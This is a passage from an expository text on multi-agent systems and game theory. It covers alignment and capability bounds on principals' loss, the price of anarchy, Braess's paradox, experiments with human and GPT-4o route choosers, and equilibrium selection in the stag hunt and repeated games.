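
They then prove a limit on the principals' loss, meaning how far their average payoff falls short of the highest possible:

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{4K}{n}\sum_i \hat m_i (1 - IA_i) + r\big[(w_0 - w_\epsilon) + (1 - CC)(w_* - w_0)\big] + R.$$

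The first term is the loss from misalignment. It grows as each agent's alignment $IA_i$ falls, with each agent's contribution weighted by $\hat m_i$, the size of its principal's payoffs. Here $n$ is the number of agents, and $K$ is a constant that depends on how the modeller measures distance between payoffs. In the brackets, $w_*$ is the agents' highest possible average payoff, $w_0$ is their average in the worst equilibrium, and $w_\epsilon$ is the lowest average their mistakes could lead to. The brackets contain the loss from mistakes plus the loss from failing to cooperate, where $CC$ is collective capability. The factor $r$ converts agents' payoffs into principals' units, and the remainder $R$ is zero if the same conversion works for everyone.

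Suppose the players in the prisoner's dilemma are two programs with exactly their owners' payoffs. They are perfectly aligned and make no mistakes, so the first two terms are zero. The highest average payoff is 3, the equilibrium average is 1, and collective capability is 0 because both programs defect. The limit is therefore $3 - 1 = 2$, which is what each owner loses, and all of it comes from failing to cooperate. The formula doesn't explain why the programs failed to do so, because collective capability measures how much of the gap the agents closed, regardless of whether they used promises, norms or institutions.

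Making the agents' preferences more alike doesn't guarantee a good result either. Sourbut and colleagues construct a family of games with perfectly controlled agents. As the number of available actions grows, collective alignment approaches 1, but the loss at the only equilibrium approaches the worst possible.

Even agents that cooperate perfectly can favour one principal over another if their payoffs are on different scales. Multiplying all of program A's payoffs by ten leaves its preferences unchanged, but mutual cooperation now gives the programs a total of $30 + 3 = 33$, while A defecting against a cooperative B gives them $50 + 0 = 50$. Programs that maximise their total would therefore have A defect and B cooperate. Their owners would get 5 and 0, which is on the Pareto frontier but gives them lower welfare than mutual cooperation.

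In Sourbut and colleagues' simulations of random games, the principals did better as each of the four measures rose. The measures are harder to apply to real systems. An analyst can estimate alignment from a sample of outcomes and payoffs, but to measure capability, the analyst has to compare what the agents achieved with what they could have achieved. Agents of fixed ability may never produce the outcomes needed for that comparison.

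In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) use the economists' term *agency loss* for the gap between what a principal intended and what the system does. They attribute this gap to agents that have their own goals and know things the principal doesn't. For example, a language model that supervises others may see their answers but not the material they worked from. This describes car 1 well, because its passenger may not know what it is maximising. But it doesn't fit the two programs in the prisoner's dilemma, whose owners could know everything about them and still lose 2 each.

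### A designer's specification

Passengers can want incompatible things, so no outcome need satisfy them all. The designer of a warehouse full of robots may have a single aim for the whole system, but still has to give each robot something to do. Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe this as two successive approximations. The designer starts with a global specification $\mathcal{F}^*$, a condition that the behaviour of the whole system either meets or fails. The designer splits it into local specifications $\hat{\mathcal{F}}_1, \dots, \hat{\mathcal{F}}_n$, typically by choosing what each agent observes and what earns it a reward. Training or programming then produces a policy for each agent that meets its local specification, at least most of the time. Altmann and colleagues use the word *emergence* for cases where

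$$\hat{\mathcal{F}}_1(\pi_1), \dots, \hat{\mathcal{F}}_n(\pi_n) \text{ all hold, but } \mathcal{F}^*(\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n) \text{ fails.}$$

They built two small examples on a grid, where an agent loses 1 for each step and gains 50 for reaching a target. They prepared each agent separately and then ran two together, as a factory might combine machines from different suppliers. In one example, each agent had to reach a target in the other's room through a single door. Each took the shortest path, which would have worked if it had been alone, but the two arrived at the door at the same moment and blocked each other until the run ended after 30 steps.

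In the other example, two agents had to collect five coins. Both went for the same coin first, and the one that arrived second then followed the other without collecting anything. The first agent collected all five coins in 20 steps. This was a failure because the designer had specified collecting every coin in as few steps as possible. It would have counted as a success if the specification had been only "collect every coin".

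Altmann and colleagues removed the deadlock by changing the local specifications. They gave one of the trained agents an extra square to visit first, so that it reached the door later, and the pair then finished in 13 steps on average. For agents that planned their routes instead of learning them, the researchers penalized steps more heavily in some places than in others, and those pairs averaged 16.8 steps. Only six of the ten training runs for the door problem had converged on a usable policy. The method also assumes that the designer's global specification is accurate, which is easier to ensure for a grid with one door than for a city's traffic.

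### Whether a group can have an aim of its own

People say that a company wants a merger or that a country wants a treaty, and this can be a good way to predict what the company or country will do. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) turns this into a criterion by defining a group as a *collective agent* if a simpler model that replaces the group with one agent pursuing one objective correctly predicts the group's behaviour, including after somebody changes part of the situation.

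The modeller needs a detailed model with all the members, a simpler one with a single agent, and two translations between them. One translation, $\tau$, turns detailed outcomes into simple ones. The other, $\omega$, turns changes to the detailed model into changes to the simple one. The simple model is a valid *causal abstraction* if, for every change $y$ that $\omega$ can translate,

$$P_{\text{detailed}}(\tau(V) \text{ after } y) = P_{\text{simple}}(V^* \text{ after } \omega(y)),$$

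where $V$ and $V^*$ are the variables of the two models. If there are several equilibria, the two models must give the same set of predictions.

Jørgensen and colleagues' main example is the *actor-critic* method, a common way of training a program by trial and error. It has two components. The critic predicts how much reward each action will earn and tries to make its predictions accurate, and the actor picks the action with the highest predicted reward. Neither component has the objective of earning reward. Suppose action 0 leads to a good state with probability 0.3 and action 1 with probability 0.8, and the chance of a reward is 0.9 in the good state and 0.1 in the bad one. An accurate critic predicts $0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.34$ for action 0 and 0.74 for action 1, so the actor picks action 1. If somebody swaps the rewards of the two states, the predictions become 0.66 and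 0.26, and the actor switches to action 0. They prove that, for any such probabilities, the actor makes the same choices as a single agent that maximised reward.

The example also shows that whether an outcome is intended can depend on the level of description. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent can intend an effect only if its decision influences the effect and the effect influences its payoff. The actor influences the state, but its payoff is the critic's prediction, which the state doesn't affect. The critic doesn't influence the state. So neither component can intend to change the state, although the single agent in the simpler model can.

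Jørgensen and colleagues also tested how well the idea works when it isn't exact. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, where each country voted on how much to pollute. Every citizen gained from pollution at home up to a point and suffered from the world total. They changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and computed the new equilibrium among all the citizens. They then trained a neural network to translate the changed preferences into objectives for five agents, one per country. In 500 new cases, they compared the pollution levels these agents would choose with the true levels. The baseline in this table always predicts the levels from before the change.

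| Voting rule | Error of the one-agent-per-country model | Error of the baseline | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the citizens' total payoff | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Take the median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Let a random citizen decide | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The first rule uses payments that make it worthwhile for citizens to report their preferences honestly. Its good score is mostly a check on the method, because the sum of the citizens' payoffs has the same mathematical form as the objective the researchers gave each country. The median vote's result is more informative, since nothing guaranteed that a country using it would behave like a single agent. When a random citizen decides, the country's objective changes with every draw, so the kind of objective the researchers tried doesn't fit, though another kind might.

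Countries that behave as single agents can still produce an outcome that none of them intended. In this model, each country ignores the harm its pollution does to the others, so together they pollute more than would be best for all five.

One objection is that the criterion is too easy to meet, because a payoff that is the same whatever happens makes every action a best response and so fits any behaviour. Jørgensen and colleagues accept this and add a condition that a *non-trivial* agent must behave differently in at least two situations. The condition excludes a rock that happens to be the right size to slow the flow of water through a pipe, an example from the post *Discovering Agents*, because the rock wouldn't change size if the pipe were wider. But it doesn't exclude a weathercock, which turns with the wind and still fits a constant payoff. Their better reply is that a constant payoff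 predicts nothing, so there is no reason to use it. They also prove that a group can't be a non-trivial agent if none of its members adjusts its policy to changes elsewhere, provided that the simpler model keeps all the information the group's decision depends on.

In other cases the criterion may seem too strict. Suppose two agents each get 2 if they both choose 1, each get 1 if they both choose 0, and get nothing otherwise. They have the same objective but fail the test, because both choosing 0 is an equilibrium (neither gains by switching alone), while a single agent controlling both choices would always choose 1 for both. Jørgensen and colleagues reply that whether the pair passes depends on how the agents reason. If each assumes that the other will adapt to its choice, both choose 1 and the pair counts as a collective agent.

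Some philosophers object to judging a group only by its outward behaviour. *Explaining collective agency* argues that an observer also has to know what an organised group's individual members believe and want. Jørgensen and colleagues don't claim that agency consists only of goal-directed behaviour. Their results give some support to examining a group's internal workings, since the voting rule determined whether a country behaved like one agent.

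A more practical limitation is that their models describe equilibria and leave out learning. The actor-critic result requires the critic's predictions to be accurate already. Early in training they aren't, so the actor may pursue a reward that doesn't exist, and a model of a single reward-maximising agent will then predict the wrong action.

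## Computing what self-interested agents settle on and what it costs

To predict what self-interested agents will do, a modeller looks for the game's equilibria. For the prisoner's dilemma, that meant checking four cells. For larger games, the calculation can be extremely hard. Most of the examples below involve roads because traffic games have a structure that makes the calculation manageable, and because researchers have compared the predictions with the behaviour of people, language models and real commuters.

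### Finding an equilibrium

John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many agents and actions has at least one equilibrium, provided that agents can choose at random between actions. Rock-paper-scissors has no equilibrium without random choice, because whatever pair of fixed choices the players make, at least one of them would do better by switching. Its only equilibrium is for each player to choose rock, paper and scissors with probability 1/3 each.

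Rock-paper-scissors is a *zero-sum* game, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss. In a two-player game of this kind, each player looks for the probabilities that guarantee the best average payoff against an opponent who knows them. Roughgarden (2017), in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, explains that finding these probabilities is a linear program, a kind of problem that computers solve quickly even when it is large, and that the two players' solutions together form a Nash equilibrium.

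Nobody has found a comparably fast method for two-player games in general. One method is to guess which actions each agent uses with positive probability, solve for the probabilities that make those actions equally good, and check that no other action is better. If each agent has 20 actions, there are about 1.1 trillion possible pairs of guesses. Roughgarden presents evidence that any method will take impractically long on some games, even if an approximate equilibrium would do. The evidence depends on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard. If that conclusion is right, equilibrium is also a less reliable prediction of what agents will do, because agents who can't find an equilibrium may never play one.

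### Correlated and coarse correlated equilibria

Some broader kinds of equilibrium are easier to compute. In an example from the same lectures, two drivers meet at a crossing.

| | B stops | B goes |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **A goes** | 1, 0 | −5, −5 |

In two equilibria, one driver goes and the other stops. In a third, each driver goes with probability 1/6, so they crash on average once in 36 meetings and each earns 0 on average. A traffic light could instead show A green and B red half the time, and the reverse the other half. Neither driver would gain by disobeying it. A driver who sees red knows the other has green, so going would earn −5 instead of 0, and a driver who sees green would lose 1 by stopping. With the light, each driver earns 0.5 on average, compared with 0 in the third equilibrium.

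This isn't a Nash equilibrium, because in a Nash equilibrium the agents randomise independently. It is a *correlated equilibrium*, a concept that the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced. Suppose somebody draws a joint action $a$ from a known distribution $\rho$ and privately tells each agent its own part, $a_i$. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no agent can gain by doing something else after hearing its part:

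$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \rho}[u_i(a) \mid a_i] \ge \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \rho}[u_i(a'_i, a_{-i}) \mid a_i] \quad \text{for every } i, a_i \text{ and } a'_i,$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' actions. In a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, an agent has to decide before hearing its part whether to follow it or commit to one fixed action. The condition is the same without the "given $a_i$":

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \rho}[u_i(a)] \ge \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \rho}[u_i(a'_i, a_{-i})] \quad \text{for every } i \text{ and } a'_i.$$

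Rock-paper-scissors shows the difference between a coarse correlated equilibrium and a correlated equilibrium. Let $\rho$ be the uniform distribution over the six outcomes that aren't draws. Both players average 0, and a player who instead commits to any one move in advance still averages 0, so $\rho$ is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But a player who is told to play rock knows that the opponent will play paper or scissors with equal probability. Switching to scissors would win half the time and draw the other half, which is better than rock's average of 0, so $\rho$ is not a correlated equilibrium.

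Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium. The two broader concepts therefore give less precise predictions, but their conditions are linear in the probabilities, so a linear program can find such an equilibrium for any payoff table small enough to write down. Some simple learning rules also lead to these equilibria, as a later section explains.

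### The price of anarchy and the price of stability

In 1999 the computer scientists Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou proposed measuring the cost of self-interest by comparing the worst equilibrium with the best possible outcome. Writing $C(a)$ for the agents' total cost,

$$\text{price of anarchy} = \frac{\text{total cost of the worst equilibrium}}{\text{lowest possible total cost}}.$$

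The *price of stability* uses the best equilibrium instead. Suppose ten neighbours can hire a bus for €100 or an equally good one for €10, and the passengers on each bus split its price evenly. If all ten take the expensive bus, each pays €10. Anyone who switched alone would also pay €10, the full price of the cheap bus, so nobody gains by switching. All ten taking the cheap bus, at €1 each, is also an equilibrium. The price of anarchy is 10 and the price of stability is 1. The gap between them is what the neighbours could save if somebody got them to switch together, and nobody would then have a reason to switch back.

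### Pigou's two roads and Braess's network

The economist Arthur Pigou described the standard example in 1920. Two roads connect the same two towns. The wide road always takes an hour, and the narrow one takes $x$ hours when a share $x$ of the drivers use it. There are so many drivers that no single driver noticeably affects the travel time.

A driver comparing the roads can see that the narrow one takes at most an hour, and less if anybody stays off it. So everybody takes it, and everybody's trip takes an hour. A planner would minimise the average time,

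$$x \cdot x + (1 - x) \cdot 1,$$

which is lowest at $x = 1/2$, where it equals 3/4. The price of anarchy is therefore 4/3. At the planner's optimum, a driver who moved from the wide road to the narrow one would save half an hour, but would slow down everyone already there by a tiny amount. Those tiny delays add up to half an hour as well. Each further driver who moves does more harm to the others than good to himself.

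The ratio depends on how steeply delay rises with traffic. If the narrow road takes $x^4$ hours, the average travel time at equilibrium is still 1 hour, but the optimal average falls to about 0.465 hours, so the ratio is 2.15. The ratio grows without limit as the power increases.

In 1968 Dietrich Braess showed that a new road can make every driver's trip longer. In a simple example, drivers go from Start to End through either A or B. The roads from Start to A and from B to End each take $x$ hours when a share $x$ of the drivers use them, and the roads from A to End and from Start to B always take an hour. The drivers split evenly between the two routes, because if one had more traffic it would be slower and some of its drivers would switch. Each trip then takes $1/2 + 1 = 1.5$ hours.

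Now somebody opens a link from A to B that takes no time to drive. The first driver to use it needs only $1/2 + 0 + 1/2 = 1$ hour, so others follow. However many do, driving from Start to B through A takes at most an hour, and so does driving from A to End through B. The direct road always takes an hour in both cases, so everybody drives from Start to A to B to End. Both congestible roads now carry all the traffic, and each trip takes 2 hours.

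A driver who returned to one of the old routes would still need $1 + 1 = 2$ hours, so no driver saves time by ignoring the link alone, although each would save half an hour if all drivers ignored it. The best possible average is still 1.5 hours, so opening the link raises the price of anarchy from 1 to 4/3.

### Why the switching stops

Both examples are *congestion games*, which the economist Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1973. Each agent picks a set of resources, such as the roads on a route, and a resource $r$ costs each of its users $c_r(k)$ when it has $k$ users. Write $n_r(a)$ for the number of agents using $r$ under joint action $a$. With finitely many agents, one function keeps track of everybody's incentives:

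$$\Phi(a) = \sum_r \sum_{k=1}^{n_r(a)} c_r(k).$$

Suppose 18 drivers choose between two routes, and each driver's cost is 210 plus 10 for every driver on the same route. With 12 drivers on one route and 6 on the other, the costs per driver are 330 and 270. A driver who switches from the busier route to the other lowers their own cost from 330 to 280, a drop of 50. $\Phi$ also falls by 50, because the busier route loses its twelfth term, 330, and the other gains a seventh, 280.

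A game is a *potential game* if it has a function like this: whenever one agent switches alone, the function changes by exactly as much as that agent's cost. Each time an agent switches to a better response, $\Phi$ falls. There are only finitely many joint actions, so the switching has to stop, and it can stop only where no agent can gain by changing alone, which is a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises.

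The proof puts no useful limit on the number of switches, and it holds only if agents switch one at a time. If all 12 drivers on the busier route moved at once, the other route would have 18 drivers and cost 390.

The drivers' switching lowers $\Phi$ but not necessarily their total cost. On a road where the delay equals the number of users $x$, the total delay is $x^2$, while $\Phi$ counts $1 + 2 + \dots + x = x(x+1)/2$. Still, the two can't be very far apart when costs are linear, meaning that $c_r(k) = \alpha k + \beta$ with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ not negative. In that case $\Phi \le C \le 2\Phi$. If $\hat a$ is the joint action with the lowest $\Phi$ and $a^*$ the one with the lowest total cost, then

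$$C(\hat a) \le 2\Phi(\hat a) \le 2\Phi(a^*) \le 2C(a^*).$$

Since $\hat a$ is an equilibrium, the price of stability is at most 2.

### Bounding the worst equilibrium

An analyst can also limit the price of anarchy without finding any equilibrium. The usual method is Tim Roughgarden's *smoothness* condition, which Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2019) review in *When Smoothness is Not Enough*. Let $J_i$ be agent $i$'s cost, and suppose the agents' costs add up to $C$. A game is $(\lambda, \mu)$-smooth, with $\lambda > 0$ and $\mu < 1$, if for any two joint actions $a$ and $a^*$

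$$\sum_i J_i(a^*_i, a_{-i}) \le \lambda C(a^*) + \mu C(a).$$

The left side adds up what each agent would pay if it alone switched from $a$ to its part of $a^*$. Now let $a$ be an equilibrium and $a^*$ the optimum. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
C(a) &= \sum_i J_i(a) \\
&\le \sum_i J_i(a^*_i, a_{-i}) && \text{(no agent gains by switching)} \\
&\le \lambda C(a^*) + \mu C(a) && \text{(smoothness)}.
\end{aligned}$$

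Moving $\mu C(a)$ to the left and dividing by $1 - \mu$ gives

$$\frac{C(a)}{C(a^*)} \le \frac{\lambda}{1 - \mu}.$$

For congestion games with linear costs, take a road where the delay equals the number of users, and say it has $x$ users at the equilibrium and $y$ at the optimum. Each of those $y$ agents, switching alone, would find at most $x + 1$ users there, including itself. Together their costs on this road come to at most $y(x+1)$. For whole numbers,

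$$y(x+1) \le \tfrac{5}{3}y^2 + \tfrac{1}{3}x^2,$$

so $\lambda = 5/3$, $\mu = 1/3$ and the bound is 5/2. The same two values work for any linear costs.

An example with three drivers reaches 5/2 exactly. Each driver has a "first" and a "second" road, and the delay on every road equals its number of users. A driver can take a short route, which uses his own two roads, or a long route, which uses the other two drivers' first roads and the next driver's second road (the third driver's "next" is the first). If all three take their short routes, each has a delay of 2. If all take their long routes, every first road has two users and every second road has one, so each driver's delay is $2 + 2 + 1 = 5$. A driver who alone switched to his short route would be the third user of his first road and the second user of his second road, so his delay would still be $3 + 2 = 5$. The long routes are therefore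 an equilibrium, with a total delay of 15 compared with an optimum of 6.

In Pigou's and Braess's examples, a single driver adds almost nothing to the traffic, so $y(x+1)$ becomes $yx$. Since $yx \le y^2 + x^2/4$, we can take $\lambda = 1$ and $\mu = 1/4$, which gives a bound of 4/3. Pigou's two roads reach this bound, so no network with linear delays and a great many small drivers is worse.

The proof uses the equilibrium condition only once, to establish that agent $i$ wouldn't gain by switching to $a^*_i$, which is fixed in advance and doesn't depend on what any agent is currently doing. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, agents can't gain on average by committing to any fixed action, so the same three lines hold with average costs in place of costs. Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, wants this extension because a bound on Nash equilibria means little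 if the agents never reach one. Nadav and Roughgarden, in *The Limits of Smoothness*, show that bounds proved this way always apply to an even larger set of distributions than the coarse correlated equilibria.

The bound can be too pessimistic when the agents' costs don't add up to the total that the analyst cares about. This can happen with tolls, which drivers count as a cost but the analyst may not. Chandan and colleagues prove that the original condition isn't exact in such cases. They give a modified condition that is exact for a broad class of congestion games, and a linear program that computes the bound.

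### When self-interest costs nothing

At an equilibrium with many small drivers, all the routes in use take the same time. At the optimum, the driver's own time plus the delay the driver causes others is the same on all the routes in use. On a road with delay $c(x)$ at traffic $x$, the delay caused to others is $x\,c'(x)$. The equilibrium is therefore optimal if drivers cause the same delay to others on every route they could take, as they do when delays don't depend on traffic. If the delay to others differs between routes, a toll can make up the difference, as a later section explains.

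The two also coincide if every road's delay is proportional to the same power of its traffic. For delays proportional to $x^d$, the delay each driver causes others is $d$ times the driver's own delay, so equalizing one across routes also equalizes the other.

This helps explain why the ratio is often close to 1 in very light and very heavy traffic. Youn, Jeong and Gastner (2007), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, consider delays of the form $\alpha x + \beta$. When there is little traffic, the constant parts dominate. When there is a great deal, the parts proportional to traffic dominate. Drivers' choices come close to the optimum in both cases. Pigou's roads show the same pattern when the amount of traffic varies:

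| Traffic, relative to the original example | Average trip at equilibrium (hours) | Average trip at optimum (hours) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.14 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.03 |

In the last row the ratio is close to 1, but everyone's trip takes twice as long as in the first row. A planner who can only reroute traffic can barely shorten the trips, because there are too many drivers. The price of anarchy treats the number of drivers as fixed, so it doesn't include the loss from too many people choosing to drive.

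The ratio doesn't always return to 1. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) describes networks of parallel roads where it keeps oscillating between two values above 1, however heavy traffic gets. The usual pattern seems to hold for real street maps. *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019) notes that the ratio starts at 1, fluctuates in intermediate traffic and then returns to 1 in studies of Boston, London and New York.

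### Tests on people and language models

*Choice of routes in congested traffic networks* (Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues, 2009) tested Braess's prediction on paid volunteers in groups of 18. Players chose routes 40 times with the link closed and 40 times with it open. Each of the two original routes had one road that took 210 points from a driver and one that took 10 points for every driver on it.

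With the link closed, the equilibrium is nine drivers on each route, at a cost of 300 each. With it open, a congestible road costs at most 180, compared with 210 for a fixed-cost road, so each driver does best by crossing over whatever the others do. When all 18 cross, the cost rises to 360 each. A planner could use the link to reduce the average cost to its minimum of 297.8 by sending two drivers across and splitting the rest evenly between the original routes. The price of anarchy is therefore 360/297.8, or about 1.21.

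The players moved towards the equilibrium as they gained experience, even though their earnings fell sharply. Over the 40 rounds with the link open, an average of 14.8 of the 18 players used it. Groups that started with the link open behaved like groups that started with it closed. Traffic varied from round to round, and this variation faded only slowly.

Players might simply have spotted the answer in a network with only two or three routes, so Gisches and Rapoport (2010), in *Degrading network capacity may improve performance*, used one with four routes, or six when two extra links were open. Their 180 students, in ten groups of 18, played 60 rounds with the links open and then 60 with them closed. The equilibrium payoff was 50 points per round with the links and 100 without. After each round, players in half the groups saw everyone's choices, while players in the other half saw only how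 many had shared their own route.

With the links open, average payoffs fell towards 50 and were about 55 in the last ten rounds in both conditions. With the links closed, they averaged 91 in the groups that saw everything and 93 in the others. Individual players behaved very differently. In one typical group, one player never changed route in either network, while four others changed almost every round. The equilibrium predicted the group's traffic well but didn't describe what most individuals did. The experimenters prohibited communication, so these results don't show what drivers would do if they could make agreements.

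Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, repeated the two-route and three-route games with 18 copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024. They gave the copies the history of the game in eight formats, which differed in three ways: whether the history was a full transcript or a short summary, whether it covered everyone's choices or only the agent's own, and whether it reported payoffs or how much more the agent could have earned on the best route. This table compares two of the formats with the equilibrium and with Rapoport and colleagues' human players, averaged over all rounds.

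| Who chose the routes | Link closed: drivers on each route | Link open: drivers crossing over |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 9 and 9 | 18 |
| People | 9.02 and 8.98 | 14.82 |
| GPT-4o, with a summary of its own choices and missed earnings | 7.86 and 10.14 | 17.71 |
| GPT-4o, with a full transcript of everyone's choices and its own payoffs | 9.03 and 8.97 | 4.74 |

With the link closed, the agents switched together from one route to the other and back, so average traffic on the two routes came out equal and the bottom row appears to match the equilibrium almost perfectly. When agents had full transcripts, the quieter route had only about 15% of the drivers in an average round, against 50% in equilibrium. With summaries it had about 40%. Average traffic alone does not show this simultaneous switching, which the potential argument excludes.

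With the link open, summaries brought the agents closer to equilibrium and generally reduced their payoffs, as Braess's paradox predicts. Goodyear and colleagues read some of the agents' reasoning and suggest that those with full transcripts focused too much on the latest round, but they call this evidence anecdotal. They tested only one model, and newer ones may depend less on the format. Still, the payoff table was the same in all eight versions, so it alone couldn't have predicted which would reach equilibrium.

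### Estimates for real roads

Youn and colleagues applied the theory to maps of main roads. Their Boston network has 88 intersections and 246 one-way links. They assumed a speed limit of 35 mph everywhere and used a standard engineering formula in which delays rise very steeply as traffic nears a road's capacity. They computed the equilibrium and the optimum for traffic from Harvard Square to Boston Common. The ratio peaked at about 1.30, with 10,000 vehicles an hour. For single journeys, the highest ratio was 1.24 across London and 1.28 across New York.

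They also closed the links one at a time. Most closures slowed the drivers down, but six in Boston, seven in London and twelve in New York made them faster. The traffic was simulated, with one starting point and one destination, and other journeys could give a different list of roads. The results make Braess's paradox plausible in real cities, but they don't justify closing any particular street.

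Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues (2016), in a paper also called *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, inferred drivers' journeys and delays from traffic data for eastern Massachusetts. Their estimates of the price of anarchy averaged around 1.5, according to Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017). *Routing Games in the Wild*, the 2017 paper, took a more direct approach. It used data from 15,875 students in Singapore, who carried sensors that logged their location every 13 seconds, to study the morning trip to school.

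Nobody can observe the optimal traffic pattern for a whole city, so Monnot and colleagues divided recorded travel times by the times Google's route planner gave for the same trips without congestion. Even optimal routing could not make trips faster than they would be on empty roads, so this ratio is an upper limit on the price of anarchy, provided that the traffic is in equilibrium. The ratio was 1.34 overall, 1.18 for public transport and 1.86 for cars. *How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (2017), an earlier paper by the same researchers, estimated that the price of anarchy was between 1.11 and 1.22. The later paper gives only the upper limit, so the true value could be anywhere between 1 and 1.34.

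It is less clear whether the traffic was in equilibrium. About 94% of students who used the same means of transport every day also kept to the same route. But students who weren't the fastest in their group of comparable neighbours took an average of 6 minutes longer than the fastest, on trips that averaged 29 minutes. They may not have known the faster route, or may have preferred a cheaper one or one they could share with friends. The sample also has few trips to the city centre, where many adults work. *Data-Driven Models of Selfish Routing* (2020), which uses later data from the same project, warns that students may not fully represent the population.

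For comparison, the worst-case ratio is 2.15 when delays rise with the fourth power of traffic, a common assumption for real roads. Monnot and colleagues calculate that a ratio that high would add 17 minutes to the average commute in Singapore. The worst case is an upper limit for every possible network, so it is a poor forecast for any particular one.

### What a ratio leaves out

The size of the ratio depends on what the analyst counts as cost. In Gisches and Rapoport's experiment, closing the links cut the equilibrium travel cost by 21%, from 240 to 190. The players received 290 points per round and kept whatever they didn't spend on travel, so the same change doubled their payoff from 50 to 100. Adding a fixed amount to every player's payoff doesn't change their incentives, but it can make the same loss look much smaller or larger when expressed as a ratio.

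A ratio of totals also doesn't show who bears the loss. In Pigou's example, everyone's trip takes an hour at equilibrium. At the optimum, half the drivers still need an hour and the other half need 30 minutes, so the planner has to decide who gets the fast road. In Singapore, car users had a higher ratio than public transport users but shorter trips. Car trips would have taken only about 12 minutes on empty roads, compared with 28 for public transport. Multiplying by the two ratios gives roughly 22 minutes by car and 33 by public transport.

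Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026), in *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents*, measured such differences in a simplified model of the Amsterdam metro, with 100 commuters travelling to the central station from each side of the city. The price of anarchy was 1 in all three versions of the network. In the version without the North–South line, which opened in 2018, the average trip at equilibrium cost 62 units from one side and 35 from the other, a gap of 27. The line reduced the gap to about 14, and a further connection would reduce it to less than 5. When the simulated commuters learned their routes by trial and error, faster learners benefited from new connections before the others adapted, so an extension could make travel more efficient overall while increasing inequality.

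## When the model allows several outcomes

The ten neighbours choosing between a €100 bus and a €10 bus had two equilibria. The definition of equilibrium gives no reason to expect one rather than the other, but the neighbours' doubts about each other are a reason to expect the cheap bus. A passenger never pays more than €10 on the cheap bus or less than €10 on the expensive one, so anyone who thinks a neighbour might switch should take the cheap bus. In other games, the same kind of doubt leads agents to the worse equilibrium.

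### The stag hunt

Two hunters each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to hunt a stag or a hare. Catching a stag takes both of them, while either can catch a hare alone.

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both hunters hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. Both prefer the joint stag hunt, and neither would gain by leaving it. But a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. If A believes that B will hunt stag with probability $p$, A expects $4p$ from the stag and 3 from a hare, so A should hunt stag only if $p$ is above 3/4.

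The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten distinguished two ways in which one equilibrium can dominate another. An equilibrium is *payoff-dominant* if it makes some agents better off than the other equilibrium does and none worse off. In a game like this one, with two agents in identical positions and two actions each, an equilibrium is *risk-dominant* if its action is the better reply to a partner who is equally likely to choose either action. Hunting stag is payoff-dominant here, but hunting hare is risk-dominant because it earns 3 on average against such a partner, while hunting stag earns 2.

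In 1988 Harsanyi and Selten held that rational players would choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium, but by 1995 Harsanyi favoured risk dominance. Some models of large populations support the later view. If agents usually play a best response to what others have been doing and occasionally make a mistake, the population spends more of its time at the risk-dominant equilibrium as mistakes become rarer. If agents instead copy whoever is doing well, they may reach the payoff-dominant one. So to predict the outcome, the modeller needs both the payoffs and an assumption about how agents revise their choices.

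Hunters need more confidence in each other when the group is larger. If catching a stag takes ten hunters, and each of the other nine turns up independently with probability $p$, a hunter should join only if $p^9 > 3/4$, which means $p$ above about 97%. Talking should help more than in the prisoner's dilemma, because a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the partner does and so gains nothing by falsely promising to hunt stag.

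### Repetition makes more outcomes possible

The one-shot prisoner's dilemma has a single equilibrium, but the repeated game can have a great many. Suppose A and B play it indefinitely with discount factor $\gamma$, and each cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. An agent that keeps cooperating earns 3 per round. One that defects earns 5 once and 1 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good when

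$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma} \ge 5 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}, \quad \text{that is, when } \gamma \ge \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The same threat can support an unequal arrangement in which both agents cooperate in odd rounds, while in even rounds A defects and B cooperates. A then averages 4 per round and B averages 1.5. B accepts this because defecting would leave it with 1 per round afterwards. Neither agent gains by deviating if $\gamma$ is at least about 0.84. Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium, however patient the agents are.

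The *folk theorem* generalises this. If agents are patient enough and can see each other's actions, an equilibrium can produce almost any average payoffs possible in the game, provided each agent gets more than the payoff the others could hold it down to (here, 1). The theorem got its name because game theorists knew the result in the 1950s before anyone had published it.

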